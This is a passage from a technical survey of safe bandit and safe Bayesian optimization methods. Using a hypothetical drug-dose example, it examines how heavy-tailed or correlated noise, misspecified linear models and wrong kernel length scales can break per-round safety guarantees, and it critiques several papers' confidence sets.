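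If the tails are heavy enough, no R is correct. Student's t-distribution resembles the normal distribution, but its tails fall only as a power of the error, so its exponential moment is infinite for every a ≠ 0. Raising R therefore cannot repair the proof, though it may still make violations rare in practice. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) lists asset returns, the value of advertising conversions and network packet delays as heavy-tailed.

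The noise can also depend on the action. The theorem permits this if R is large enough for every action the learner might play. An engineer who measures the noise at a cautious starting point and uses that figure as R may underestimate the noise elsewhere.

Dependence on past noise also breaks the proof, because the theorem requires the noise to have a mean of zero given everything that happened before. A drifting sensor violates this condition even if each error, taken alone, has the assumed distribution. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, as assumed, but successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. Over 100 rounds, the sum of the errors is then typically about four times as large as it would be if they were independent. With λ = 0.01 in the dose example, the interval excludes the true weight with a probability of about 14%. In about half of these cases, it ends below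 the true weight, which is the dangerous direction.

*Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (Abélès, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) constructs confidence sets for this situation. It assumes that the dependence fades, so that the expected noise in a round, given everything up to d rounds earlier, is at most φ_d in size. The proof sorts the rounds into d groups whose members are d rounds apart, treats each group as nearly independent, and combines the groups with a union bound. The squared radius grows roughly in proportion to d, with an additional term of order tφ_d. The learner must also ignore the latest d readings when it picks an action. The tails still have to be sub-Gaussian, and the user has to know how fast the dependence fades. The available actions are fixed in advance in this setting, whereas a certified safe set changes with the readings, so the result does not directly yield a safe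 algorithm.

### Estimators that a few readings cannot move

For heavy tails, the usual replacement for the sub-Gaussian condition is a bound on a lower moment,

E[ |η_t|^(1+ε) ] ≤ u, with ε between 0 and 1.

This ε is a tail exponent, not the misspecification level (the gap between the true constraint and the closest function in the assumed class), which often has the same symbol. The condition bounds the variance by u when ε = 1 and allows infinite variance when ε is smaller.

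A learner can keep the ordinary estimate and compute a wider margin from the variance, but if only the variance is known, the margin is too wide for exploration in practice. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives such margins for the kernel estimate under several noise classes. The noise term in each margin is a multiplier times the standard deviation (for sub-Gaussian noise, the constant R) times the length of the vector of weights that the estimate gives to the readings. In round 100, with δ = 0.01 and a grid of 100 inputs, the multiplier is about 6.4 for sub-Gaussian noise and about 18,000 when only the variance is known. The multipliers differ so much because the first depends on the logarithm of 1/δ and the second on the square root of 1/δ, and both margins have to hold at every grid point in every round.

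The ordinary estimate is the problem here, because one reading can move it arbitrarily far. Robust estimators limit this influence and restore the logarithm, and three of them are common in the bandit literature:

- Median-of-means divides the readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If the clinic splits its 100 readings into ten groups, a stray of −50 lowers one group's average from 0.8 to −4.2 and hardly changes the median.
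- Truncation replaces every reading larger than some threshold c by zero. This introduces a bias of at most u/c^ε, if u bounds the moment of the readings themselves, and the margin has to include it.
- Huber regression uses a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold τ, so a stray reading pulls no harder than one that is off by τ. With τ = 0.5, the stray of −50 moves the estimate in the dose example from 1.538 to 1.528.

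With known variance and a single dose of 0.5, a median over 21 groups of about 250 readings estimates the toxicity to within 0.2 with 99% probability. That is enough to start certifying doses above 0.5 after about 5,300 readings, compared with 84,000 for the sub-Gaussian radius with R = 12.8. The comparison somewhat favors the median, because its 99% guarantee covers only one planned look at the data, while the sub-Gaussian radius holds in all rounds.

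*Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conditions these methods require. Median-of-means algorithms need a fixed set of actions and must play the same action repeatedly to form groups. Truncation algorithms need a moment bound on the whole reading, including the signal, so their margin does not shrink to zero even if the noise does. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) uses truncation with a Gaussian process and also needs a moment bound on the readings. To set such a bound for a safety constraint, the user must already know something about the size of the constraint values that the learner is supposed to find out.

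Wang and colleagues base their algorithm on Huber regression, which avoids both restrictions. The learner can choose each action based on earlier readings, and the computing time per round does not grow with the number of past readings. The user still has to supply a moment bound for the noise and the norm bound S. The regret grows as d · T^(1/(1+ε)) up to logarithmic factors. For noise with finite variance (ε = 1), this is the same √T rate as under sub-Gaussian noise. Tajdini and colleagues improve the dependence on the dimension d for ε < 1 with an algorithm that eliminates actions in phases. They also prove a lower bound, but a gap remains between it and the upper bound for ε < 1.

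These results concern regret, but the Huber method seems suited to safety too. The one-line safety proof requires only a valid margin for every action in every round, whichever estimator produced it. A designer could therefore use the Huber margin in the rule for the certified safe set.

### What if nobody knows u?

A user who cannot state R may find u no easier to state, since both describe rare events. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) analyses how not knowing u or ε affects regret in ordinary bandits with finitely many separate actions. If the learner knows ε but not u, the best balanced regret guarantee grows as T^((1+ε)/(1+2ε)). With finite variance, that is T^(2/3) instead of √T, or about 464 instead of 100 for T = 10,000, ignoring constants. If ε is also unknown, a single algorithm can still achieve regret that grows more slowly than T for each fixed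 ε, but no algorithm can do so uniformly over all ε.

Genalti and Metelli explain that this is because an action with mostly poor rewards may have a rare, enormous one, and the learner has to keep exploring to rule this out. In a safety problem, the rare value is a danger, and further exploration may cause the harm.

Suppose a second drug has weight 2 but gives the same readings as the drug of weight 1.6, except that each round has a one-in-a-million chance of a reading that is higher by 400,000 times the dose. These rare readings raise the average toxicity from 1.6 to 2 times the dose, so the noise around the true value still has mean zero. Over 10,000 rounds, the two drugs produce identical data with a probability of 99%, but every dose above 0.5 is unsafe for the second drug. A learner that has to be safe for both can therefore hardly ever go above 0.5, the limit b/S that it had before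 the first reading. The same argument covers any number of rounds if the rare readings are made rarer and proportionally larger.

So without some restriction on the tails, readings cannot enlarge the certified set. A bound u solves this by excluding the second drug, whose noise at a dose of 0.5 has a variance of about 40,000. Like the norm-agnostic bandits, Genalti and Metelli's learner can do without a bound only because its mistakes do no harm beyond adding regret.

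### Confidence sets for unbounded noise

Some recent results keep the ordinary estimate and weaken the sub-Gaussian condition less drastically. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues replace it with the Bernstein condition, which holds for noise whose tails fall exponentially, such as Laplace noise. The exponential moment then needs to be finite only for small a. They build a different supermartingale from the hyperbolic cosine of the length of the accumulated noise vector, and obtain confidence ellipsoids that hold in all rounds simultaneously, including in infinite-dimensional kernel spaces. The learner may use any rule to choose actions based on past readings. The user must supply a variance and a scale for the tail, and the theory does not cover noise from Student's t-distribution.

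Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, allow heavier tails. Their intervals for an unknown mean require only a known bound on some absolute central moment of order greater than two, and become as narrow as the classical normal ones as the data accumulate. They also reduce the extra width caused by a cautious R. In sub-Gaussian experiments with 1,000 readings, they were about 0.77 times as wide as standard intervals when the true standard deviation was half of R, and about 0.63 times as wide when it was a quarter of R. But every reading must have the same mean, so a clinic could use these intervals for repeated readings at one dose, but not for a regression over doses that change from round to round. The paper's ellipsoids for vector data have the same restriction.

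A confidence set can even do without a noise constant if the noise is symmetric. *Finite Sample Analysis of Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Linear Regression* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) studies a method called Sign-Perturbed Sums. To test a candidate weight vector, the method computes the residuals, which are pure noise if the candidate is the true vector, and sums them weighted by the actions. It then recomputes the sum many times with the residuals' signs flipped at random. Symmetric, independent noise has the same distribution after the flips, so the true vector's original sum should not stand out from the perturbed sums. The method rejects candidates whose original sum does. The resulting set contains the true vector with exactly the chosen probability, and it can be enclosed in a slightly larger ellipsoid that is easier to use. The strays of ±50 satisfy the symmetry condition.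 However, the actions must not depend on the noise, so the guarantee would cover doses fixed beforehand but not a learner that raises the dose after good readings.

| Source | Noise | Supplied by the user | Actions chosen from earlier readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Finite moment of order 1+ε given the past | Moment bound, S | Yes |
| Tajdini and colleagues | Independent, finite moment of order 1+ε | Moment bound, ε | Yes, in phases |
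| Genalti and Metelli | Finite moment of order 1+ε for each action | No tail constants | Yes, but separate actions without a linear model |
| Martinez-Taboada and colleagues | Exponential tails | Variance and tail scale | Yes |
| Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada | Sub-Gaussian; for scalars also a finite moment above the second | R or a moment bound | No, the mean must stay constant |
| Szentpéteri and Csáji | Independent and symmetric | No noise constant | No |
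| Teutsch and colleagues | Independent, from bounded noise to finite variance | B and constants for the noise class | Needs a further argument |
| Abélès and colleagues | Sub-Gaussian with fading dependence | Norm bound, R and rate of decay | Yes, with a delay |

Teutsch and colleagues target safe Bayesian optimization and test their margins in a safe control task, but their main theorem assumes independent and identically distributed noise. If the learner picks inputs in response to earlier noise, the weights in the estimate also depend on that noise, so concentration inequalities for fixed weights no longer apply directly. None of the bandit algorithms in the table includes a per-round safety rule.

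### Sampling the noise instead of bounding it

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, do combine heavy-tailed noise with a per-round safety rule. Their algorithm is a version of SafeOpt that assumes a known RKHS norm B. In place of R, it takes a simulator of the noise. In round t it draws m_t noise values, the scenarios, and records the largest absolute value, here called e_t. With a single unknown function, m_t is the smallest number for which

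(1−ν)^(m_t) ≤ 6κ/(π²t²).

With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the values in the paper, this means 71 draws in the first round and 158 in round 100. The confidence radius is

β_t = B + √(ρ_t/λ) · √( e_1² + … + e_t² ),

where ρ_t is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ and always lies below 1.

This radius covers the worst case, in which all the errors push the estimate in the same direction, and makes no allowance for errors that cancel. If the learner measures the same input t times, the uncertainty σ_t shrinks as 1/√t, but the noise part of β_t grows as √t. The margin due to noise therefore stays at about the size of a typical e_t, however many measurements the learner takes. For normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the margin is about 0.27. The method treats noise much as if it were bounded, and it suits applications where the noise is small compared with the distance to the safety threshold.

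In the heavy-tailed experiment, the noise at input a was |a|/5 times a draw from Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The new algorithm remained safe, while SafeOpt with the standard sub-Gaussian radius evaluated unsafe inputs. But SafeOpt's noise parameter R was set to 10⁻⁵, and the noise at a = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is 11,000 times as large. Normal noise of that size would also have invalidated SafeOpt's confidence intervals, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the heavy tails.

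The heavy tails may have contributed little. A t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom exceeds five times its scale about once in 1,900 draws. A normal distribution with the same variance exceeds that threshold about once in 130,000 draws, but neither event is likely in a run of a few dozen evaluations. A more informative comparison would give the baseline an R that matches the largest standard deviation in the domain, so that only its assumption about the tails is wrong. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 iterations without a violation, but they assumed normal noise there.

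Their method also requires more knowledge than the usual theorem, because the user must know the noise's whole distribution to sample from it, rather than just a constant. Tokmak and colleagues suggest that a user who knows only R can sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation R, which they regard as conservative, but this can underestimate how often large errors occur. For example, noise that equals 2R or −2R with a total probability of 22%, and zero otherwise, is sub-Gaussian with constant R, while normal noise exceeds 2R in size only about 4.6% of the time. If the user builds the simulator from past readings, it may contain no strays. At the rates in the dose example, a record of 500 readings has a 61% chance of including neither a −50 nor a +50.

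The scenario theorem also limits the risk in each round rather than over a whole run. It states that, with confidence 1−κ over the draws, the noise in each round exceeds its bound e_t with probability at most ν = 0.1. The word "simultaneously" in the theorem applies to these per-round probabilities, not to the noise values. If each round had a 10% chance of exceeding its bound, all 30 rounds of a run would stay within their bounds only 4% of the time. The paper nevertheless claims safety in all rounds with probability 1−ν. The earlier norm estimate had a similar problem, because a limit on the error in one iteration was used for a whole run.

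The actual figures are better than 4%. If the simulator is exact and the noise is continuous, a new error exceeds all 71 draws with probability 1/72, and this probability falls as m_t grows. All errors then stay within their bounds with a probability of about 77% over 30 rounds and 26% over 200. The method is safer than these figures indicate, because the radius uses only the sum of the squared bounds. An error can exceed its bound without harm if the other bounds are loose enough to compensate, which is likely with normal noise. This is less certain with heavy tails, since one huge error can outweigh all the rest.

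For a run of known length, the proof seems easy to repair. With 30 rounds, the user could set ν to 0.1/30, so that the per-round chances of an excess add up to at most 10%. The algorithm would then draw about 4,300 scenarios in the last round instead of 135, which takes little computing time for standard distributions. It would also be more cautious, because the noise margin widens with the largest draw. For the t-distribution in the experiment, the largest of 4,300 draws is typically about 1.6 times the largest of 135.

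## What happens when the constraint is not truly linear?

The harm from a low norm bound fades as readings accumulate, but if the assumed function class is wrong, more readings can make the learner less safe. The confidence radius has no term for this error, so the confidence set keeps shrinking around a line that fits the constraint only where the learner has taken readings.

### More readings, less safety

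Suppose toxicity rises faster than the dose. At dose x the true toxicity is g(x) = 0.4x + 0.6x³ and the limit is b = 1, so the highest safe dose is 1. The learner assumes toxicity is θx for some unknown θ. The settings are λ = 1, S = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The learner takes all its readings at a dose of 0.5, where the true toxicity is 0.275, and the noise averages out.

The line 0.55x passes through the same point, so it fits the readings perfectly and the learner cannot detect the curve from them. After ten readings, V is 3.5, the estimate is 0.393 and the margin is 0.707. The upper end of the interval for θ is then 1.100, and the learner certifies doses up to 0.91, which are safe. After 1,000 readings, the estimate is 0.548 and the margin is 0.087. The learner then certifies doses up to 1.57, where the toxicity is almost three times the limit.

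| Readings at 0.5 | Upper end of the interval for θ | Highest certified dose | True toxicity at that dose (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 1.26 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.635 | 1.57 | 2.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.550 | 1.82 | 4.33 |

The certified dose passes the true limit at the 21st reading. Until then, the learner is safe only because its interval is still wide. A smaller δ hardly helps, since setting δ = 0.0001 only lowers the certified dose after 1,000 readings from 1.57 to 1.56.

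A learner that plays the highest certified dose after its first ten readings, instead of taking 1,000 readings at one dose, soon measures the steeper part of the curve. Its doses stay near 0.88 for a while, then approach 1 from below, reaching about 0.96 after about 120 readings. The danger arises when a learner collects many readings in one region and then moves far outside it. Chaudhary and Kalathil's two-stage algorithm does this by design, because it explores only near the baseline action.

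The gradual approach also depends on the shape of the toxicity curve. If toxicity followed 0.55x up to a dose of 0.9 and then jumped above the limit, the first evidence of the jump would come from a patient who had already received an unsafe dose.

With several drugs, a linear model can be exactly right for each drug alone and wrong for the combination. Suppose two drugs at doses x₁ and x₂ have a toxicity of 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + x₁x₂. If the clinic only tests each drug alone, the product term is always zero and the readings are linear at every dose. With enough of these readings, the learner will certify one unit of each drug together as safe. It predicts a toxicity of 0.8, but the true value is 1.8.

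### A margin for the model error

The learner can allow for a wrong function class if the user knows how wrong it is. Let ε now be the misspecification level, so that some vector θ∗ satisfies |g(x) − θ∗ᵀx| ≤ ε for every available action x. Each reading is then

z_s = θ∗ᵀx_s + m(x_s) + η_s,

where m(x_s) is the model error at x_s and is never larger than ε in size. Substituting this into the ridge estimate adds one term to the error formula, xᵀV_t⁻¹ Σ x_s m(x_s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this term is at most w_t(x) times the length of the vector Σ x_s m(x_s) as measured by V_t⁻¹. That length is at most the square root of Σ m(x_s)², which is at most ε√n after n readings. The radius therefore grows from β_t to β_t + ε√n. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove this bound for kernel models, of which the linear model is a special case.

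A second correction is necessary because the interval now covers θ∗ᵀx, and the true constraint can be ε higher. The certified set becomes the actions with

θ̂_tᵀx + (β_t + ε√n) w_t(x) + ε ≤ b.

If the noise condition holds and ‖θ∗‖ ≤ S, then with probability at least 1−δ, every action that satisfies this inequality is safe in all rounds. The proof adds two terms to the earlier one. The argument about the noise still holds despite the model error, because m(x_s) is fixed once the learner chooses x_s. Knowing ε is therefore enough for per-round safety, but the learner may have very few actions it can play.

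With repeated readings at a single dose x₀, the product ε√n · w_t(x) approaches ε|x|/x₀. Together with the second correction, the added margin is about ε(1 + |x|/x₀), which is 2ε at x₀ and 3ε at twice that dose. More readings at x₀ won't remove this margin. A better estimator won't either, because readings at x₀ can determine only g(x₀), and every slope between (g(x₀) − ε)/x₀ and (g(x₀) + ε)/x₀ is consistent with that value.

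For doses between 0 and 1, the line closest to the cubic curve is 0.85x, and ε is 0.15. The corrected rule certifies doses up to 0.63 after 10 readings, 0.78 after 100 and 0.91 after 1,000, and this maximum approaches the true limit of 1 from below. This case is unusually favorable. The curve lies 0.15 below the line at a dose of 0.5 and 0.15 above it at 1, so the correction is exactly as large as it needs to be.

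A user who doesn't know the curve would not find the line 0.85x. Suppose the user starts from 0.55x, the line that fits the readings, and somehow obtains a correct bound on the error relative to it. That bound is 0.45, the error at a dose of 1. After 1,000 readings, the corrected rule certifies no dose above 0.36, which is below the starting dose of 0.5, where the learner has measured a toxicity of 0.275 a thousand times. A sensible implementation would keep the starting dose in the certified set anyway, but the learner could not move beyond it.

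ε also depends on the range of actions. If doses up to 1.5 are available, the closest line has a slope of 1.41 and ε rises to 0.51. Even with unlimited readings at 0.5, the rule would then certify only doses up to 0.32. For doses up to 2, ε is 1.2, which is more than the limit b, so the rule certifies nothing. The user therefore has to restrict the learner to a range where the linear model is roughly right, and choosing that range requires some knowledge of where the constraint bends.

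Small errors matter much less. With ε = 0.01 in the dose example, ε√n does not exceed β_t until about 20,000 readings. If the other conditions hold, a learner that ignored the error would exceed the limit by at most ε(1 + |x|/x₀), which is 0.03 at twice the measured dose. A clinic could allow for this by setting b slightly lower.

### Small regret is not safety

Bandit researchers have studied wrong function classes for years, but mainly for rewards. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, remark that the assumption of a correct class is "never true in practice", although the theory usually treats it as mild. They give the standard regret bound for a d-dimensional linear model with error ε as

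d√T + ε√d · T,

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 4, ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the two terms are 400 and 200 for T = 10,000, but 4,000 and 20,000 for T = 1,000,000. The model error dominates in the long run.

The factor √d in the second term depends on the learner being free to play any action. It can then spread its readings so that the width w_t(x) is at most about √(d/n) everywhere, which keeps the correction ε√n · w_t(x) to at most about ε√d. A safe learner may take readings only inside its certified set, so it has to extrapolate when it considers a larger dose, and the factor |x|/x₀ applies.

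Bogunovic and Krause show that part of the loss is unavoidable, using a reward that is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it is ε. An algorithm will almost surely never hit that point, so it loses ε in every round. The same construction explains the second correction in the safety rule. A constraint may be linear everywhere except at one action, where it is ε higher, and the learner cannot detect this by measuring other actions. It can therefore safely try a new action only if the value it predicts is at least ε below the limit.

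Nobody has a formula that bounds the gap between a patient's toxicity curve and a straight line, but sometimes ε is known because the algorithm's designer introduced the error. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) studies a bandit whose available actions change over time in a correlated way. Its method replaces the changing action sets with one fixed set of averages and delays the feedback. If the influence of past action sets shrinks at least as fast as C · β^t over t rounds, with β < 1, a long enough delay limits the resulting error to 2C · T^(−c), where the designer chooses c > 1. With C = 1, c = 1.5 and T = 10,000, the error is at most 0.000002, and a slightly larger radius covers it.

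When ε is unknown, a learner can still achieve almost the same regret. Bogunovic and Krause present an algorithm that works in phases of doubling length. In each phase, it repeatedly plays the most uncertain of the remaining actions, then eliminates those that look inferior under confidence bounds computed as if ε were zero. These bounds may be wrong, so the algorithm may eliminate the best action, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that an action almost as good always survives.

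When the available actions change, the same paper uses several copies of an algorithm, each with a different guess at ε. If T is 10,000 and the measure of the kernel's complexity is 10, there are five copies, with guesses from 0.32 down to 0.02. A master algorithm distributes the rounds among the copies and drops any copy whose rewards fall short of what its guess implies.

Neither approach provides safety. In the phased algorithm, the most uncertain action is often the one furthest from those already tried, which in a clinic may be the highest dose. In the second approach, a copy whose guess is too low would certify too many actions, and the master could detect this only after the copy had played some of them. Certifying a bad action may harm a patient, which is worse than the small loss of reward from mistakenly eliminating a good one.

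No method of learning ε can solve this in general. Readings at a dose of 0.5 are identical for the line 0.55x, whose limit is 1.82, and for the cubic curve, whose limit is 1, so a learner that has to be safe for both can't go above 1. Steeper curves through the same point have limits arbitrarily close to 0.5. Without an upper bound on ε, or some other restriction on how the constraint can bend, the learner may play only what it already knows to be safe.

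### Errors that vanish at the limit

Liu and colleagues avoid the otherwise unavoidable loss by defining model error differently. They allow an error at each action of at most ρ times that action's shortfall from the best reward, where ρ < 1. The linear model must therefore be exact at the best action but can be far off at poor ones. LinUCB, a standard algorithm that plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound, again has regret of order √T if ρ is at most of order 1/(d√log T). A second algorithm, which eliminates actions in phases, tolerates a ρ of order 1/√d regardless of how long the run is.

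This doesn't carry over to safety directly, because a linear constraint has to be accurate near the limit b, not near the action with the best reward. Liu and colleagues do not study constraints, but their definition has a natural counterpart:

|g(x) − θ∗ᵀx| ≤ ρ |b − g(x)|.

Under this condition, the line and the true constraint give the same set of safe actions, although they may differ on how safe each action is. The cubic curve satisfies the condition for doses up to 1, with the line x and ρ = 0.55. Ignoring noise, a learner that knew this ρ could certify doses up to 0.74 from readings at 0.5, then up to 0.93 from readings at 0.74, and up to 0.996 from readings at 0.93. The margin shrinks as the learner approaches the limit, whereas a uniform ε leaves a fixed margin.

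The condition is much stronger with several drugs. It requires the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations to be flat, which the interaction in the two-drug example rules out. The user would also have to know ρ.

### Using a richer model

A more obvious remedy is to choose a model that includes the true constraint. If the learner uses both x and x³ as features, the cubic example is exactly linear in the two unknown weights, 0.4 and 0.6, and the original theorem applies without any ε. After 1,000 readings at 0.5, the learner certifies doses up to 0.83, which are safe. Readings at one dose cannot separate the two weights, so the interval correctly stays wide at other doses. The learner can then take readings at 0.83 to tell the weights apart. Exploration is slower with this model, and the guarantee still fails if toxicity is not a weighted sum of x and x³.

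Kernel methods go much further. With the squared exponential kernel, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, so Tokmak and colleagues regard membership in the RKHS as a generally unrestrictive assumption. But the norm bound B must then be at least as large as the approximating function's norm. A performance curve with a sharp corner is not in this RKHS, and approximating the corner more closely takes higher frequencies, which add exponentially more to the norm. A small ε therefore requires a very large B, and the user has to accept a larger ε to keep B moderate.

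Bogunovic and Krause accordingly define ε as the distance to the closest function with norm at most B. Their correction increases β_t by ε√n/√λ. For a safety constraint f(x) ≥ h, the corrected rule would be

μ_t(x) − (β_t + ε√n/√λ) σ_t(x) − ε ≥ h.

This correction can be extremely conservative away from the data. With ε = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and 100 readings, it is 5 at an unexplored input with σ_t(x) = 1. A tighter correction is possible because the estimate μ_t(x) is a weighted sum of the readings, so model errors of at most ε can shift it by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The algorithm can compute these weights, and they are close to zero far from the data, which makes the tighter correction small there too.

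B cannot be chosen by drawing random functions from the Gaussian process and computing their RKHS norms. Such functions are rougher than those in the RKHS, and Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* that their RKHS norm is infinite with probability 1. Even a function that really came from the user's Gaussian process would therefore violate the condition behind the safety theorem.

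### A wrong length scale

The kernel's length scale ℓ is at least as important as its type. Take a bell-shaped function exp(−x²/2), which is a single squared exponential kernel function with length scale 1 and has norm 1 under that kernel. If the user assumes a length scale ℓ instead, the squared norm is

1 / ( ℓ √(2 − ℓ²) ).

The norm is 1.06 for ℓ = 1.2 and 1.89 for ℓ = 1.4, and it is infinite for ℓ ≥ √2 ≈ 1.41. Overestimating the length scale by 42% therefore makes every finite B wrong. Underestimates are far less harmful in this respect, since the norm is only 1.23 for ℓ = 0.5 and 2.66 for ℓ = 0.1. But a short length scale reduces the distance over which the learner can certify new inputs, so exploration may stall.

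In the earlier noiseless example with B = 5, the function starts at 1, the threshold is 0, and the learner certifies inputs up to a distance of about 0.2ℓ. If the true length scale is 1 but the user enters 2, the learner certifies inputs up to a distance of 0.40 instead of 0.20. A function of norm 5 under the true kernel can fall to −0.94 at a distance of 0.40, so the learner may certify an unsafe input.

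Choosing the length scale from the data creates another problem. The safety theorem assumes a kernel fixed in advance, but Fiedler and colleagues note that users of Bayesian optimization often adjust such parameters during the run. A few readings from a smooth region can suggest a length scale that is too long for the rest of the function. Tokmak and colleagues discuss a 2019 algorithm by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause that gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound, so that the function class eventually includes the true function. The algorithm has no safety guarantee and doesn't determine when the class is large enough, whereas per-round safety would require a large enough class from the first round.

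Neiswanger and Ramdas illustrate the loss of coverage with a function drawn from one Gaussian process and a learner that uses another with different parameters. The learner's band was already narrow and wrong after three observations, and it had not recovered when the experiment ended at 60. The experiment included no safety constraint, so it shows a loss of coverage but not an unsafe action.

Tokmak and colleagues tested a safe algorithm with the wrong kernel by repeating their one-dimensional experiment with kernels other than the one that had generated the function. The algorithm, which estimates the norm from data, explored without a violation, but they state that no theoretical guarantee covers this case. The norm estimate may have helped, because fitting readings from a function that is too rough for the assumed kernel requires a large norm. For example, noiseless readings of the bell-shaped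 function at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply a norm of at least 2.26 if the user assumes ℓ = 2. This protection is incomplete, since the algorithm never raises its estimate when later readings reveal more roughness. The test also covered only one synthetic function.

### Confidence sets that tolerate a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas propose a confidence set that remains valid when the Gaussian process is a poor description of the function. They use the process only as a tool for weighing candidate functions. For each candidate f, they compute

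R_t(f) = the average of L_t(g)/L_t(f) over functions g drawn from the process,

where L_t is the likelihood of the readings so far. For the true function, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value, whatever process the user chose, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ in all rounds with probability at least 1−δ. The confidence set consists of all functions in some class F with R_t(f) < 1/δ. A bad choice of process makes the set larger but not invalid, and the learner may use any rule to choose its inputs. It could therefore play only those inputs that are safe under every function in the set.

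The potent drug from the discussion of norm bounds shows the benefit. Its true weight is 8, and the clinic has ten readings at a dose of 0.1 with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The user's prior for the weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, which makes a weight of 8 nearly impossible. With δ = 0.01, the set still includes all weights from 0.3 to 15.7, and the learner certifies doses up to 0.064, about half the toxic limit of 0.125. The ordinary interval with λ = 1 and S = 1 ended at 1.97 and certified doses up to four times the toxic limit.

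The method requires normal noise with known variance, and the true function must belong to F. Neiswanger and Ramdas leave the choice of F to the user, who might specify it by a norm bound or a limit on the slope, but they stress that some restriction is unavoidable. If F contains only straight lines, the method's guarantee does not hold for the cubic curve. With the same prior and 1,000 readings at 0.5, it certifies doses up to 1.69, where the true toxicity is 3.56, while the ordinary rule stopped at 1.57.

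## Why does the learner not notice that its confidence set has failed?

The learner's reported uncertainty depends on where it took its readings, but not on what the readings were. In the linear version, the matrix V_t and the width w_t(x) depend only on the actions and λ. The radius β_t depends on these and on R, S and δ, which the user fixed in advance. A clinic that has planned its doses could therefore compute every future margin β_t w_t(x) before drawing any blood. The readings change only the estimate. Bogunovic and Krause note that σ_t in the kernel version does not depend on the observed values either.

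### A narrow margin around a bad fit

Suppose the learner fits a straight line to the cubic toxicity curve, as before, but now takes readings at two safe doses, 0.5 and 0.9. The margin on the slope shrinks from 0.394 with ten readings at each dose to 0.043 with 1,000. By then the line is clearly a bad fit. At dose 0.5 it predicts a toxicity of 0.403, but the readings average 0.275, and the gap is about 40 times the standard error of that average. The learner still certifies doses up to 1.18, where the true toxicity is 1.45, because its margin is the same as it would be if the readings had fallen exactly on a line.

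Estimating the noise level from the residuals, as textbook regression does, would hardly help here. The bad fit would raise the estimated noise from 0.1 to 0.144, which would widen the margin only from 0.043 to 0.048.

*Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (2014) calls it a "somewhat disappointing feature" of Gaussian processes that their uncertainty doesn't depend on the values of the readings. In a Student-t process, the uncertainty grows everywhere by the same factor when the readings vary more than the kernel predicts. This corrects a wrong scale, but it can't reveal a change in the function where no readings have been taken yet.

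If the user fits the kernel to the data, the uncertainty depends indirectly on the readings, as *Functional Gaussian processes for regression with linear PDE models* (2014) points out. But fitting can make the problem worse, because an overestimated length scale narrows the band further. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 application in which wrong kernel parameters led to safety violations. Many groups now fix these parameters beforehand, although according to the review it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

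A band that is too narrow can also keep the learner from taking the readings that would correct it. In an experiment by Neiswanger and Ramdas with a wrong prior and no safety constraint, a standard algorithm for finding a function's minimum kept evaluating inputs near 10, although the minimum was near −3.

### After the first overdose

In the potent-drug example, where the true weight is 8 and the user entered S = 1, the learner certified a dose of 0.507. If it plays that dose and the noise is zero, the reading is 4.06, four times the limit. V rises from 1.10 to 1.36, the estimate rises from 0.73 to 2.11, and the interval for the weight becomes 0.98 to 3.23. Using the same rule, the learner now certifies doses up to 0.31, and the true toxicity at 0.31 is 2.48.

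After this reading, the interval still contains weights between 0.98 and 1, so it is consistent with the assumed norm bound |θ| ≤ 1. A second unsafe reading, at 0.31, moves the interval to [1.41, 3.58], which contradicts the bound. But the standard algorithm does not compare the interval with the bound, so it continues to use S = 1.

If the learner always plays the highest certified dose, the overdoses gradually get smaller. Toxicity falls to within 10% of the limit after about 200 more rounds, but the certified dose becomes safe only after about 1,900.

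SafeOpt may correct itself even less. In the pseudocode that Fiedler and colleagues give, the new safe set is the old one plus any newly certified inputs, so it never shrinks. A wrongly admitted input stays in the set even if the algorithm then measures a value far below the threshold there. Whether the algorithm plays it again depends on how uncertain and how promising it still looks. The linear algorithms that recompute their certified set from the current ellipsoid can at least remove an action.

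### Small excesses take many unsafe readings to detect

A reading of 4.06 is hard to overlook, but most violations near the boundary are much smaller. Suppose the toxicity limit is 1, the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, and the learner keeps playing a dose with a toxicity of 1.05. About 31% of the readings will be below the limit. At a safe dose with a toxicity of 0.95, about 31% will be above it, so the learner can't tell from a single reading whether a dose is safe.

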